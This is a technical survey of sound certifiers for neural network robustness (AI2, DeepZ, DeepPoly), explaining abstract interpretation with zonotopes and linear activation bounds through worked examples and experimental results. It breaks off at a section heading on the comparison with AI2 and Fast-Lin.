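# DeepZ, DeepPoly and related methods: certifying neural networks with linear bounds on activation functions

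## Certifying a neural network by over-approximation: the problem and the terms

DeepZ and DeepPoly are computer programs that prove facts about trained neural networks. Usually they prove that an image classifier will give an altered picture the same label as the original, as long as no pixel changes by more than a set amount. Such programs are called certifiers or verifiers. Researchers at ETH Zurich built DeepZ in 2018, shortly after a system called AI2. *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepPoly. All three systems work by over-approximation. They compute a set that contains every output the network can produce from the allowed inputs, usually along with some it cannot, and then check whether the property holds for the whole set.

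### Adversarial examples and local robustness

The need for proofs goes back to 2013, when Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, that they could make a network mislabel an image by changing it in a way people can hardly see. They managed this for every sample they tried, on every network they studied, and called the altered images adversarial examples. Finding one takes a deliberate search for the small change that does the most damage, because random changes do much less. In one of their tests on handwritten digits, a classifier still labelled about half the images correctly under noise so heavy that people could hardly read them, while adversarial images with roughly a sixteenth of that distortion brought accuracy to zero. A network can therefore pass many random tests and still fail on an image almost identical to one it labels correctly.

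In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that these networks have the weakness because they are close to linear, and used that idea to build a fast attack. The attack computes how the network's error changes with each pixel, then shifts every pixel by the same small amount in the direction that increases the error.

Local robustness is the absence of adversarial examples around one input. A network is locally robust on a region X if it gives the same label to every input in X. Most experiments take X to be a ball in the L-infinity norm, which measures the distance between two images by the largest change in any single pixel. Around an image c, the ball of radius ε is

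X = { x : |x_i − c_i| ≤ ε for every pixel i }.

When brightness runs from 0 to 1, ε = 0.1 lets all pixels change at once, each independently by up to a tenth of the full range. In *AI2*, Gehr, Mirman and colleagues studied a different region, brightening, where any pixel above 1 − δ may take any value from its current one up to full white. The DeepPoly paper also covers rotations.

Robustness is a modest property to prove. Albarghouthi's *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) points out that nobody can define mathematically what it is to recognise a cat, so full correctness cannot be the goal, whereas robustness is easy to define. A certificate for one image gives no guarantee about the next. Robustness also doesn't imply that the label is right, since a network that labels every image a cat is perfectly robust. Experimenters therefore usually exclude images that the network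 misclassifies before any perturbation.

The region contains too many images to check one by one. A small greyscale image of a digit has 784 pixels, and even if each could take only two values, there would be 2^784 images, or about 10^236. For one brightening problem in which 84 pixels could vary, Gehr and colleagues counted more than 10^1154 images at ordinary computer precision.

### What the network computes

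These networks mostly alternate between affine layers and activation functions. An affine layer maps a vector x to Wx + b, so each of its neurons outputs a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. Convolutional layers, the standard kind for images, are affine layers that apply the same few weights at every position in the image. An activation function acts on each neuron separately. The most common one is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. The last layer outputs one score per label, and the network predicts the label with the highest score.

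In the survey *SoK*, Li, Xie and Li (2020) formulate robustness as a minimisation problem. For the correct label t and each other label j, the task is to find the smallest value of score_t − score_j over the region. If all these minima are positive, the network is robust in that region.

Certifying a purely affine network would be easy, because the worst case puts each pixel at one end of its interval. ReLU makes certification hard. If a neuron's input stays positive over the whole region, ReLU leaves it unchanged, and if it stays negative, the output is always 0. But an unstable neuron, whose input may have either sign, switches between these two linear rules. With k unstable neurons there can be 2^k combinations of rules to consider, and the exact problem is NP-complete.

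### Sound and complete

A certifier is sound if every property it reports as proved is true. It is complete if, given enough time, it proves every true property and refutes every false one, normally by producing a counterexample. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "not proved" is sound. Sound certifiers should therefore be judged by how much they prove and how fast.

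AI2, DeepZ and DeepPoly are sound and incomplete. They compute a guaranteed lower bound on the true minimum in the problem above. Suppose the smallest margin between two scores is 0.4. A lower bound of 0.1 proves robustness against that label. A lower bound of −0.2 is also valid, but it is too loose to prove robustness, so the certifier returns "not proved" even though the network is robust. It would return the same result if the true margin were −0.1 and an adversarial example existed, so "not proved" doesn't establish whether the network is robust.

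Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, use the term false alarm for a failure to prove a property that is true. They explain that people accept false alarms because complete methods generally needed several hours for networks of hundreds or thousands of neurons. Li and colleagues report that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee to certify even a fixed fraction of the largest ε that a complete method could certify for a given input. This result concerns the worst case, and trained networks may be easier to certify, so researchers largely have to measure the tightness of a fast certifier (how little its bounds exceed the true range).

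Soundness also depends on the arithmetic that a proof assumes. A proof for exact real numbers may not hold when the network runs on a computer that rounds. Urban and Miné ask that tool developers state such assumptions.

### Abstract interpretation

These certifiers are based on abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in the late 1970s as a way to reason about all runs of a program at once. Engineers use analysers built on it to check flight software. In *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks*, Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) write the goal for a network N as N(X) ⊆ ψ, which means that every output that N produces from an input in the region X lies in the set ψ of permitted outputs.

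Since N(X) is too complicated to compute, the analysis encloses it in a simpler shape. It first picks an abstract domain, the family of shapes it may use. It encloses X in one of them and then carries the shape through the network layer by layer. The rule for each layer is its abstract transformer, which takes a shape enclosing the layer's inputs to a shape enclosing its outputs. Write γ(a) for the set of points inside a shape a. A transformer T for a layer f is sound if

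f(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(T(a)) for every shape a,

meaning that no real output ever falls outside. Soundness carries over when one transformer follows another, so the final shape contains all of N(X). If that shape lies wholly inside ψ, the property holds. If part of it sticks out, the part may contain real outputs or only spurious points that the enclosing added, and the analysis cannot tell which.

Gehr and colleagues compare three domains on a toy example with the four points (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2).

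- A **box** gives each variable its own interval. The smallest box around the points is 0 ≤ x1 ≤ 2, 1 ≤ x2 ≤ 3, which contains 9 points with whole-number coordinates.
- A **zonotope** writes each variable as a centre plus a weighted sum of noise symbols, unknowns that range over [−1, 1] and that several variables can share. Here x1 = 1 + 0.5e1 + 0.5e2 and x2 = 2 + 0.5e1 + 0.5e3. Because e1 appears in both, x1 and x2 tend to rise together, and this cuts off two corners of the box. It leaves 7 whole-number points. A zonotope is always symmetric about its centre.
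- A **polyhedron** is the set of points that satisfy a list of linear inequalities. The list x2 ≤ 2x1 + 1, x2 ≤ 4 − x1, x2 ≥ 1, x2 ≥ x1 gives the tightest convex shape around the four points, with 5 whole-number points inside.

The next step applies the affine map y1 = 2x1 − x2, y2 = x2, and the goal is to prove that y1 ≥ −2. This is true, because the four points give y1 the values −1, 1, −1 and 2. The box yields y1 ∈ [−3, 3], and the proof fails because the box includes the corner (0, 3), which is not one of the points and gives y1 = −3. In the zonotope, y1 becomes 0.5e1 + e2 − 0.5e3, which ranges over [−2, 2], so the proof just succeeds. The polyhedron yields [−1, 2], the true range.

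Tighter shapes generally take more computation. A box needs two numbers per neuron, while general polyhedra can need exponentially many inequalities, which rules them out for networks with thousands of neurons. Zonotopes lie in between, and DeepPoly uses a restricted kind of polyhedron. Zonotopes and polyhedra lose no precision at affine layers, because an affine map takes each shape to another of the same family. They lose precision at unstable ReLUs, where AI2 splits the shape into two cases and joins the results, while DeepZ and DeepPoly enclose the function between straight lines. *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters (2025)* notes that there is in general no single best sound transformer, which helps explain why so many certifiers exist.

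### The running network

The DeepPoly paper illustrates its method on a network small enough to work through by hand. The network has two inputs, x1 and x2, which each range over [−1, 1], like the pixels of a two-pixel image. It has two hidden layers and two output scores, x11 and x12, and every affine step and every ReLU gets its own variable. The property to prove is that x11 > x12 for all inputs in this square, which means the network gives them all the first label. The table lists each variable's true range beside the range that box arithmetic finds.

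| Variable | Definition | True range | Box range |
|---|---|---|---|
| x3 | x1 + x2 | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| x4 | x1 − x2 | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| x5 | ReLU(x3) | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| x6 | ReLU(x4) | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| x7 | x5 + x6 | [0, 2] | [0, 4] |
| x8 | x5 − x6 | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| x9 | ReLU(x7) | [0, 2] | [0, 4] |
| x10 | ReLU(x8) | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| x11 | x9 + x10 + 1 | [1, 5] | [1, 7] |
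| x12 | x10 | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |

The box range is first too wide at x7. Since x5 and x6 can each reach 2, box arithmetic adds the two maxima to get 4. But they cannot both reach 2 at once, because that would require x1 + x2 = 2 and x1 − x2 = 2, hence x1 = 2, which is outside the region. The true maximum follows from three cases. If x3 and x4 are both positive, then x7 = (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2x1, which is at most 2. If only one is positive, x7 equals that one, which is also at most 2. If neither is positive, x7 = 0. So x7 lies in [0, 2], and the box range is twice as wide as it should be.

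The property holds with a margin of at least 1, because x11 − x12 = x9 + 1 (the x10 terms cancel) and x9 is never negative. Boxes cannot prove it, since x11 ∈ [1, 7] and x12 ∈ [0, 2] only place the margin in [−1, 7], which includes negative values. Tighter intervals alone would not help, because even the true ranges [1, 5] and [0, 2] give [−1, 5]. Intervals do not record that the same x10 feeds both outputs. A certifier that tracks such dependencies can cancel the shared terms.

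### The images and the networks used in experiments

Papers on certification often use two image datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 × 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs of 32 × 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, in ten classes such as airplane and bird. CIFAR-10 networks are more fragile, so experimenters test them at smaller ε. A typical value for CIFAR-10 is 0.008, about two steps on the 0-to-255 brightness scale, while some MNIST networks are tested at 0.1 or more. The usual score is verified robustness, the share of tested images for which the certifier proves local robustness.

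That score depends heavily on how the network was trained. An undefended network is trained only for accuracy; the DeepPoly paper labels such networks "Point".

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is an attack that starts from a training image and takes repeated small steps that raise the network's error, moving the image back into the allowed region whenever a step takes it outside. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained networks on the images this produces, in effect minimising the worst error that the attack can find. Their best MNIST network kept more than 89% accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried, and their CIFAR-10 network kept 46%. These results don't prove that the networks would resist attacks that were not tried, and Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that isolated points with much higher error might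 exist that PGD does not find.

*Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks* (Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, 2018) introduced DiffAI, which uses abstract interpretation during training. DiffAI pushes a shape enclosing the whole input region through the network and adjusts the weights to reduce the worst error that the resulting shape allows. This favours networks that keep the enclosing shapes tight, so the trained networks are easier to certify as well as harder to attack.

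In the DeepPoly experiments, Singh and colleagues compared all three kinds of training on the same small convolutional architecture. Both DeepZ and DeepPoly proved robustness more often on the defended networks than on the undefended one, and most often on the DiffAI network. That ranking does not measure robustness alone. Li and colleagues note that complete verifiers can certify high robustness for networks with strong attack-based training, where most incomplete verifiers cannot. A low score on a PGD-trained network may therefore reflect loose bounds more than a fragile network. Two certifiers' scores are comparable only on the same network, images and ε.

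## AI2: splitting each ReLU into cases and joining the results

Before AI2, programs that proved properties of neural networks mostly relied on constraint solvers. The strongest was Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues published in 2017. It assigns a value to every neuron and repairs violated constraints one at a time. If it repairs the same ReLU too often, it splits the problem into two cases, one where the neuron's input is positive and one where it is negative. At worst, it works through every combination of these cases. Urban and Miné report that one proof about networks for aircraft collision avoidance took Reluplex more than two days.

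AI2 also splits each ReLU into two cases, but it merges them before moving on to the next neuron, so the number of cases doesn't multiply. However, merging can add points that the network never produces.

### Networks as conditional affine functions

Gehr and colleagues write the network as a conditional affine function. Such a function is an affine map Wx + b, a list of cases, or a composition of other conditional affine functions. Each case pairs a condition with a function, and the first condition that x satisfies decides which function applies. Conditions may only combine comparisons of the forms x_i ≥ x_j, x_i ≥ 0 and x_i < 0.

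The ReLU of neuron i has two cases:

ReLU_i(x) = x if x_i ≥ 0, and Z_i x if x_i < 0,

where Z_i is the identity matrix with row i replaced by zeros. Multiplying by Z_i sets neuron i to 0 and leaves the other neurons alone. A layer of n neurons applies its affine map, then ReLU_1, then ReLU_2, and so on up to ReLU_n.

Convolutional layers fit the same pattern once the image is written as one long vector. For example, sliding a 2 × 2 filter over a 4 × 4 image is the same as multiplying that vector by a 9 × 16 matrix whose rows each hold the same four weights in different positions. The language also covers max pooling, a layer that keeps only the largest value in each small block of neurons. Each position that could hold the largest value needs its own case, so a 2 × 2 block has four cases.

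To carry a shape a through one ReLU, AI2 computes

T(a) = (a ⊓ (x_i ≥ 0)) ⊔ Z_i(a ⊓ (x_i < 0)).

The meet ⊓ encloses the part of the shape that satisfies a condition, and the join ⊔ encloses the union of two shapes. If neuron i is never negative on the shape, the second meet is empty and the shape passes through unchanged.

An abstract domain therefore has to supply only affine maps, meets with linear conditions, joins and an empty element. AI2 takes boxes, zonotopes and polyhedra from an existing library, Apron. Gehr and colleagues explain in a short summary of the work that meets are exact for polyhedra, and that the join of two polyhedra is the smallest convex shape containing both. With zonotopes, both operations can add spurious points.

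### A two-dimensional example

The AI2 paper continues the toy example with the four points (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2). After the affine map (2x1 − x2, x2), the network applies a ReLU to each coordinate. The goal is to prove that the second output is at least as large as the first. The noise symbols e1, e2 and e3 range over [−1, 1] unless the table gives a narrower range.

| Shape | Step | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
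|---|---|---|---|
| z0 | enclose the four inputs | 1 + 0.5e1 + 0.5e2 | 2 + 0.5e1 + 0.5e3 |
| z1 | apply the affine map | 0.5e1 + e2 − 0.5e3 | 2 + 0.5e1 + 0.5e3 |
| z2 | meet z1 with x1 ≥ 0 | as z1, with e2 in [0, 1] | as z1 |
| z3 | meet z1 with x1 < 0 | as z1, with e2 in [−1, 0] | as z1 |
| z4 | keep z2 as it is | as z2 | as z2 |
| z5 | set the first coordinate of z3 to 0 | 0 | 2 + 0.5e1 + 0.5e3 |
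| z6 | join z4 and z5 | as z4 | as z4 |
| z7 | apply the second ReLU | as z6 | as z6 |

At the ReLU, AI2 first loses precision in the meet. The shape z1 is a hexagon, and its part with x1 ≥ 0 is a pentagon with corners (0, 1), (1, 1), (2, 2), (1, 3) and (0, 3). A pentagon has no centre of symmetry, so it cannot be a zonotope. AI2 approximates it by narrowing the range of e2. The resulting z2 contains the pentagon plus a triangle that extends left to (−1, 2), so its area is a third larger than the pentagon's.

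The join adds no extra points in this example, because the negative case collapses to the line segment from (0, 1) to (0, 3), which already lies inside z4. So z6 is the same as z4. The second ReLU changes nothing either, because the second coordinate stays between 1 and 3.

In z7 the second output is never smaller than the first, so the proof succeeds. The smallest difference between them is zero, as it is in two of the four real outputs, (1, 1) and (2, 2). AI2 cannot prove that the first output y1 is at least 0, although y1 is the output of a ReLU and so is never negative. The case x1 ≥ 0 applies the identity to everything in z2, including the negative points that the meet allowed, and no later step removes them.

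### The choice of enclosure on the running network

The same difficulty appears at the first ReLU of the running network. There x3 = x1 + x2 and x4 = x1 − x2, so the pair (x3, x4) fills a diamond with corners at distance 2 from the origin. The part with x3 ≥ 0 is a triangle. Because zonotopes are centrally symmetric, any zonotope containing a triangle has at least twice its area, so even the smallest possible meet doubles the area. Several zonotopes reach this minimum, including the rectangle 0 ≤ x3 ≤ 2, −2 ≤ x4 ≤ 2 and the original diamond.

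If the meets return rectangles, x5 and x6 each range over [0, 2] independently after both ReLUs of the first layer, and their sum x7 can reach 4, as in the box analysis. The two x10 terms still cancel in a zonotope, so the final margin is x9 + 1, which lies in [1, 5]. This is enough to prove the property.

Suppose instead that the first-layer meets return the whole diamond. This enclosure allows x5 = −2, which no ReLU can output, but it preserves the bound x5 + x6 ≤ 2. So x7 lies in [−2, 2], the next ReLU cuts this to [0, 2], and the margin comes out as [1, 3], its true range. Both enclosures are sound and have equal area, but this one gives a better final bound, which cannot be determined from the first layer alone.

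### What the join loses, and keeping several zonotopes

Joins involve a similar choice. *A Logical Product Approach to Zonotope Intersection* (Ghorbal, Goubault and Putot, 2010) explains that there is in general no single smallest zonotope enclosing two others, only minimal ones, which cannot shrink further but need not contain one another.

Anderson, Pailoor and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization and Abstraction*, give a small network on which the join spoils a proof. Its inputs x1 and x2 range over [0, 1], and its hidden layer computes

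r1 = ReLU(x1 − 3x2 + 1) and r2 = ReLU(3x2 + 1).

The score for class A is r1 + 1.1r2 − 3 and the score for class B is −r1 + r2 + 1.2. For every input, class B scores higher by at least 0.1. Only the first ReLU is unstable, and after the split, class B scores higher throughout both pieces. Their join, however, includes the point r1 = r2 = 2, where both scores equal 1.2, so the proof fails. No input produces this point, because r2 = 2 requires x2 = 1/3, and then r1 equals x1, which is at most 1.

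AI2 can avoid this loss by keeping the pieces separate. In its bounded powerset domain, an abstract element is a set of up to N zonotopes, representing their union. The join then puts both pieces into the set, and N = 2 is enough to prove the property of Anderson and colleagues' network. With no limit, k unstable ReLUs could produce 2^k zonotopes. So when the set has more than N, AI2 repeatedly replaces the two zonotopes whose bounding boxes have the closest centres with their join, until N remain.

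This reduces only the imprecision introduced by the join. In the example with z0 to z7, keeping z4 and z5 separate would not help prove y1 ≥ 0, because z4 itself contains negative values of y1.

Keeping up to N shapes also takes more computation, because every later step has to process all of them. Gehr and colleagues found that the running time grows polynomially with N. Anderson and colleagues, who had no access to the original program, reimplemented AI2 and ran it on 602 brightening problems, with a limit of 1,000 seconds of processor time per problem. On their convolutional network, the version with 64 zonotopes ran out of time on every problem.

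Charon's developers compared their certifier with AI2. Charon divides the input region when a proof fails and uses a learned rule to decide how many zonotopes to keep. It solved 84.7% more problems than AI2 did with one zonotope and 59.7% more than AI2 did with 64, so AI2 solved only about 16% more problems with 64 zonotopes than with one. Charon's lead is partly due to its search for counterexamples, since a refuted property counts as solved and AI2 can only prove properties.

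### What AI2 proved in its own experiments

Gehr and colleagues tested AI2 on 10 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each image they tried six brightening bounds δ between 0.001 and 0.085, giving 60 properties per dataset. The networks were either convolutional, with up to 53,000 neurons, or fully connected, with up to nine layers of 200 neurons (written 9×200).

AI2 checked each property of the convolutional MNIST network within 1.5 minutes. With boxes, it proved no properties when δ was 0.025 or more, while with zonotopes it still proved 80% of them at 0.025 and 0.045. The CIFAR-10 network took up to an hour, and zonotopes had a smaller advantage there. At the two largest values of δ, boxes and zonotopes proved the same properties.

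The comparison of domains is clearest on the 9×200 MNIST network, where boxes proved 11 of the 60 properties and a single zonotope proved 43. Gehr and colleagues give a total of 45 for 64 zonotopes. However, they also report that 64 zonotopes proved more properties than a single zonotope did at four separate bounds, which would require a total of at least 47, so the exact gain is uncertain. On the CIFAR-10 network of the same size, boxes proved 25 properties and a single zonotope proved 35. General polyhedra took several days on even the smallest networks, and Gehr and colleagues report no proof rates for them.

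On networks of up to 600 neurons, Reluplex and AI2 proved roughly the same properties. On larger networks, Reluplex mostly exceeded the time limit of one hour per property. For the 6×200 MNIST network, AI2 with 64 zonotopes proved 57 properties and Reluplex proved 3. For the 9×200 network the counts were 45 and 0, although Reluplex refuted some properties, which AI2 cannot do. When Gehr and colleagues removed the time limit and gave Reluplex properties that AI2 had already proved, it often needed more than 24 hours.

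The difference in speed is large enough to be convincing, but the proof rates are based on little data. The six regions around each image are nested, so a network that is robust at one δ is also robust at every smaller δ, and the 60 properties provide far fewer than 60 independent tests. Brightening is also a fairly mild perturbation for MNIST because it doesn't change the black background, which makes up most of the image.

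Gehr and colleagues also used AI2 to compare defences against attacks. They retrained the convolutional MNIST network with three defences. For each of 20 random images, they computed the direction in which the fast attack of Goodfellow and colleagues would move the image, and searched for the longest step in that direction that AI2 could prove safe. The average was 0.026 for the original network, 0.031 after training with a penalty based on the fast attack, and 0.042 with a variant that also used attacks on other networks. The PGD training of Mądry and colleagues reached 0.209 and had the longest proven step on all 20 images. Each proof covers only steps along one line, so it doesn't rule out attacks in other directions.

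### Why later certifiers stopped splitting and joining

Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018) introduced DeepZ in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*. They describe AI2's treatment of ReLU as slow and imprecise, and attribute this to the zonotope join. ReLU is exactly linear in each case, but AI2 then has to fit a single zonotope around both cases. Since AI2 ends up with one zonotope anyway, a certifier can skip the split and directly compute the zonotope that best encloses the ReLU. DeepZ does this, and it was faster and tighter than AI2 in Singh and colleagues' measurements.

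Each join takes longer in a larger layer. Goubault and Putot's *A zonotopic framework for functional abstractions* (2009) gives a join procedure whose running time is proportional to the number of variables times the number of noise symbols. A layer with 200 unstable neurons needs 200 joins, and each join has to process all 200 neurons, even though a ReLU changes only one of them.

The joins also have to run one after another, because the split for the second neuron starts from the shape that the first neuron's join produced, as z7 starts from z6 in the example. AI2 therefore can't make full use of hardware that could handle thousands of neurons at once. In the DeepPoly paper, Singh and colleagues write that AI2's transformers cannot be parallelised efficiently, and they ran every certifier on a single thread to keep the comparison fair.

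ReLU and max pooling divide into finitely many affine cases, but the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), is curved everywhere, so no finite list of affine cases describes it exactly. A certifier could cut the curve into short pieces and approximate each one. Pulina and Tacchella tried this with a constraint solver in 2010, in what Urban and Miné describe as the first formal verification method for neural networks. Their test network had three hidden neurons, and making the approximation ten times more precise made the encoding a hundred times larger. Enclosing the whole curve between two straight lines avoids splitting it into cases.

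Later methods used splitting again in branch and bound, which divides a problem only where the bounds are too loose and doesn't rejoin the parts.

Gehr and colleagues showed that abstract interpretation could analyse convolutional networks with tens of thousands of neurons, which no earlier sound analyser could handle, and that zonotopes can prove far more properties than boxes with an acceptable amount of computation. DeepZ kept AI2's zonotopes and exact affine step, and replaced only the rule for activation functions. *Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation on Neural Networks via Grids Approximation* (Zhang and Wiklicky, 2026) also builds on AI2's framework and reuses its two-dimensional example, but it tracks how probability spreads over the outputs and does not provide a worst-case guarantee.

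## DeepZ: one sloped band per activation function

DeepZ encloses the graph of each activation function between two parallel lines. This band gives the neuron's output as an affine form, the expression in noise symbols that a zonotope uses to represent each variable. Singh and colleagues derived bands for ReLU, sigmoid and tanh, in each case choosing the slope that minimises the band's area.

### The band for ReLU

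The band depends on the interval [l, u] in which the neuron's input x lies. In a zonotope, l is the centre of x minus the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients, and u is the centre plus that sum. A stable neuron needs no band because its output equals x if l ≥ 0 and 0 if u ≤ 0.

For an unstable neuron, with l < 0 < u, DeepZ uses a parallelogram with vertical sides at l and u and two parallel edges of slope λ, where λ is between 0 and 1. The lower edge is y = λx, which touches the graph of ReLU at 0 and never rises above it. The upper edge is y = λx + c, and c has to be large enough to keep this line above the graph. Because ReLU is convex, it is enough to check the two ends:

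- at x = l, where ReLU gives 0, c must be at least −λl;
- at x = u, where ReLU gives u, c must be at least (1 − λ)u.

The best c is the larger of these two numbers, and the area of the parallelogram is c(u − l). For slopes up to u/(u − l), the condition at u is the stricter one, and the area is

A1(λ) = (1 − λ) · u · (u − l),

which shrinks as λ grows. For steeper slopes, the condition at l is stricter, and the area is

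A2(λ) = λ · (−l) · (u − l),

which grows with λ. Both are therefore smallest where they meet, at λ = u/(u − l). This is the slope of the chord from (l, 0) to (u, u), and the chord becomes the upper edge of the band.

To write the band as an affine form, DeepZ takes the line halfway between the two edges and adds a new noise symbol that moves the output up or down by half the band's height:

y = λx + μ + μ · e_new, with λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −ul / (2(u − l)).

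Albarghouthi gives the example x = e1, which ranges over [−1, 1]. Here λ = 0.5 and μ = 0.25, so y = 0.25 + 0.5e1 + 0.25e2. The output shares e1 with the input, so the zonotope's bounds on y rise with x. When x = 1, y must lie between 0.5 and 1. A flat band (λ = 0) is the same as a box and would allow any y from 0 to 1 for every x. But the sloped band's lower edge falls to −0.5 at x = −1, so it allows negative outputs, which a ReLU can't produce.

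### How good the smallest area is

At the best slope, the band's area is u · |l|. The tightest convex enclosure of an unstable ReLU, known as the triangle relaxation, is the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), which has exactly half that area. As with AI2's meets, any zonotope containing a triangle has at least twice the triangle's area, so no zonotope in the input-output plane has a smaller area than DeepZ's band.

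DeepZ doesn't use the triangle itself, as the solver Planet already did, because the triangle isn't a zonotope. Its new noise symbol would need extra inequalities that tie it to the others, and adding up coefficients would no longer be enough to find a neuron's range. *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* (Singh, Laurel and colleagues, 2025) describes a domain called star sets that allows such inequalities. It is tighter than zonotopes, but may require solving two linear programs for every ReLU.

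Minimizing the area also doesn't guarantee the best result. The box and the sloped band are both sound, and each contains points that the other excludes. A best transformer would have to produce a zonotope that lies inside both, but the overlap of two zonotopes is generally not a zonotope. Singh and colleagues conclude that no best zonotope transformer exists for an unstable ReLU. They write that DeepZ's band is in theory no tighter than the box, but that in practice the verifier can prove more with it because it preserves the dependence between input and output.

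### What the step costs

DeepZ's ReLU step changes the form of only one variable. For an unstable neuron with p noise symbols, it multiplies the centre and the p coefficients by λ, adds μ to the centre and appends one new coefficient, so the time is proportional to p. The steps for neurons in the same layer are independent, so DeepZ, unlike AI2, can process the whole layer in parallel. Singh and colleagues considered minimising the volume of the whole output zonotope instead of the area for each neuron, but rejected this because it takes too much computation and would no longer treat neurons separately.

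The new noise symbols make later layers slower to analyze. An MNIST image with every pixel perturbed starts with 784 symbols, one per pixel. If the first hidden layer has 200 unstable neurons, the forms in the next layer can have 984 symbols, and every weight in that layer multiplies a whole form. Stable neurons add no symbols, so the analysis slows down as ε grows, because wider input intervals make more neurons unstable. Albarghouthi notes that in practice people limit the number of symbols by occasionally eliminating some during the analysis.

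DeepZ also stores each coefficient as a small interval and rounds the interval's ends outwards, so rounding errors in DeepZ's arithmetic can't invalidate a proof.

### The band for sigmoid and tanh

Sigmoid and tanh are S-shaped: they always rise, with a slope that increases up to some point and decreases after it. Over an interval [l, u], the slope is therefore smallest at one of the two ends. DeepZ takes

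λ = min(f′(l), f′(u)).

Since f rises at least as fast as a line of slope λ everywhere in the interval, f(x) − λx never decreases. It is smallest at l and largest at u, which gives both edges of the band:

f(l) + λ(x − l) ≤ f(x) ≤ f(u) + λ(x − u).

The area is (f(u) − f(l) − λ(u − l)) · (u − l), which shrinks as λ grows. But λ can't exceed the smaller end slope. If it exceeded f′(l), for example, the lower line would rise above the curve just to the right of l. The affine form is

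y = λx + μ1 + μ2 · e_new,

where μ1 = ½(f(u) + f(l) − λ(u + l)) and μ2 = ½(f(u) − f(l) − λ(u − l)). The DeepZ paper prints μ2 without the outer brackets, but the half applies to the whole expression. For tanh, the slope to use is f′(x) = 1 − tanh²(x).

For a sigmoid whose input lies in [−2, 2], the slope at both ends is about 0.105, and the form is y = 0.105x + 0.5 + 0.171e_new. The output ranges from 0.119 to 0.881, exactly the range of the sigmoid over that interval. The ReLU band, by contrast, includes outputs that ReLU can't reach.

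Singh and colleagues' proof that the band has the smallest area therefore applies only among bands whose output range is exactly [f(l), f(u)]. In the same example, a band parallel to the chord, with slope 0.19, has less than a quarter of the DeepZ band's area but a slightly wider output range, about [0.08, 0.92].

When the interval reaches the flat parts of the curve, the slopes at its endpoints become very small, so the band is almost a box. Tanh flattens sooner than sigmoid. On [−2, 2], the sigmoid band is 45% as high as the box, while the tanh band is 85% as high and so captures little of how the output depends on the input.

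### DeepZ on the running network

The inputs of the network in the running example are x1 = e1 and x2 = e2. Three of its four ReLUs have the input range [−2, 2], so λ = 0.5 and μ = 0.5. The fourth, which computes x9, has the input range [−1, 3], so λ = 0.75 and μ = 0.375.

| Variable | Affine form | Range |
|---|---|---|
| x3 | e1 + e2 | [−2, 2] |
| x4 | e1 − e2 | [−2, 2] |
| x5 | 0.5 + 0.5e1 + 0.5e2 + 0.5e3 | [−1, 2] |
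| x6 | 0.5 + 0.5e1 − 0.5e2 + 0.5e4 | [−1, 2] |
| x7 | 1 + e1 + 0.5e3 + 0.5e4 | [−1, 3] |
| x8 | e2 + 0.5e3 − 0.5e4 | [−2, 2] |
| x9 | 1.125 + 0.75e1 + 0.375e3 + 0.375e4 + 0.375e5 | [−0.75, 3] |
| x10 | 0.5 + 0.5e2 + 0.25e3 − 0.25e4 + 0.5e6 | [−1, 2] |
| x11 | 2.625 + 0.75e1 + 0.5e2 + 0.625e3 + 0.125e4 + 0.375e5 + 0.5e6 | [−0.25, 5.5] |
| x12 | same as x10 | [−1, 2] |
| x11 − x12 | 2.125 + 0.75e1 + 0.375e3 + 0.375e4 + 0.375e5 | [0.25, 4] |

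The margin x11 − x12 again reduces to x9 + 1, which DeepZ bounds below by 0.25. This proves the property, although the true margin is at least 1.

The missing 0.75 comes from the negative outputs that the bands allow. In reality x7 is never negative, so the ReLU after it changes nothing. But in the zonotope x5 and x6 can each be negative, so x7 can be as low as −1. DeepZ therefore treats that ReLU as unstable and adds another band, whose lower edge reaches −0.75.

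If the bias of x11 is 0.5 instead of 1, the margin becomes x9 + 0.5. The true margin is still at least 0.5, but DeepZ computes [−0.25, 3.5] and can't prove the property. AI2 would still prove it with either of its enclosures from earlier, because both keep x9 from going negative. DeepZ would also prove it if only x9 had a flat band. That band has the range [0, 3] and four times the area of the sloped one, but it gives a margin of at least 0.5. The slope helps with upper bounds. Flat bands in the first layer would let x7 reach 4, as boxes do, while sloped bands limit it to 3. Whether the lower or upper bound matters more depends on the property and the later weights, and DeepZ's rule uses neither.

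The loss of precision can grow with depth. In their 2025 monograph, Singh and colleagues analyse a network with a single unstable neuron, where the true margin between the two scores is at least 0.2. DeepZ's lower bound on the margin is about 0.12, which is enough for a proof. At the worst input, the unstable neuron receives −0.1 and outputs 0, but the band allows an output of −0.042. This output counts twice in the margin, which accounts for the whole gap between 0.2 and DeepZ's bound.

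*Boosting Robustness Certification of Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of a network with two hidden layers on which DeepZ's proof fails. The first score always exceeds the second by at least 1.25, but DeepZ's forms give a lower bound of −0.45 on this difference. The loose band in the first layer widens the input range of an unstable neuron in the second, which makes that neuron's band larger too. Singh and colleagues use this example to argue for correcting the ranges with a solver between layers.

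### The comparison with AI2 and Fast-Lin

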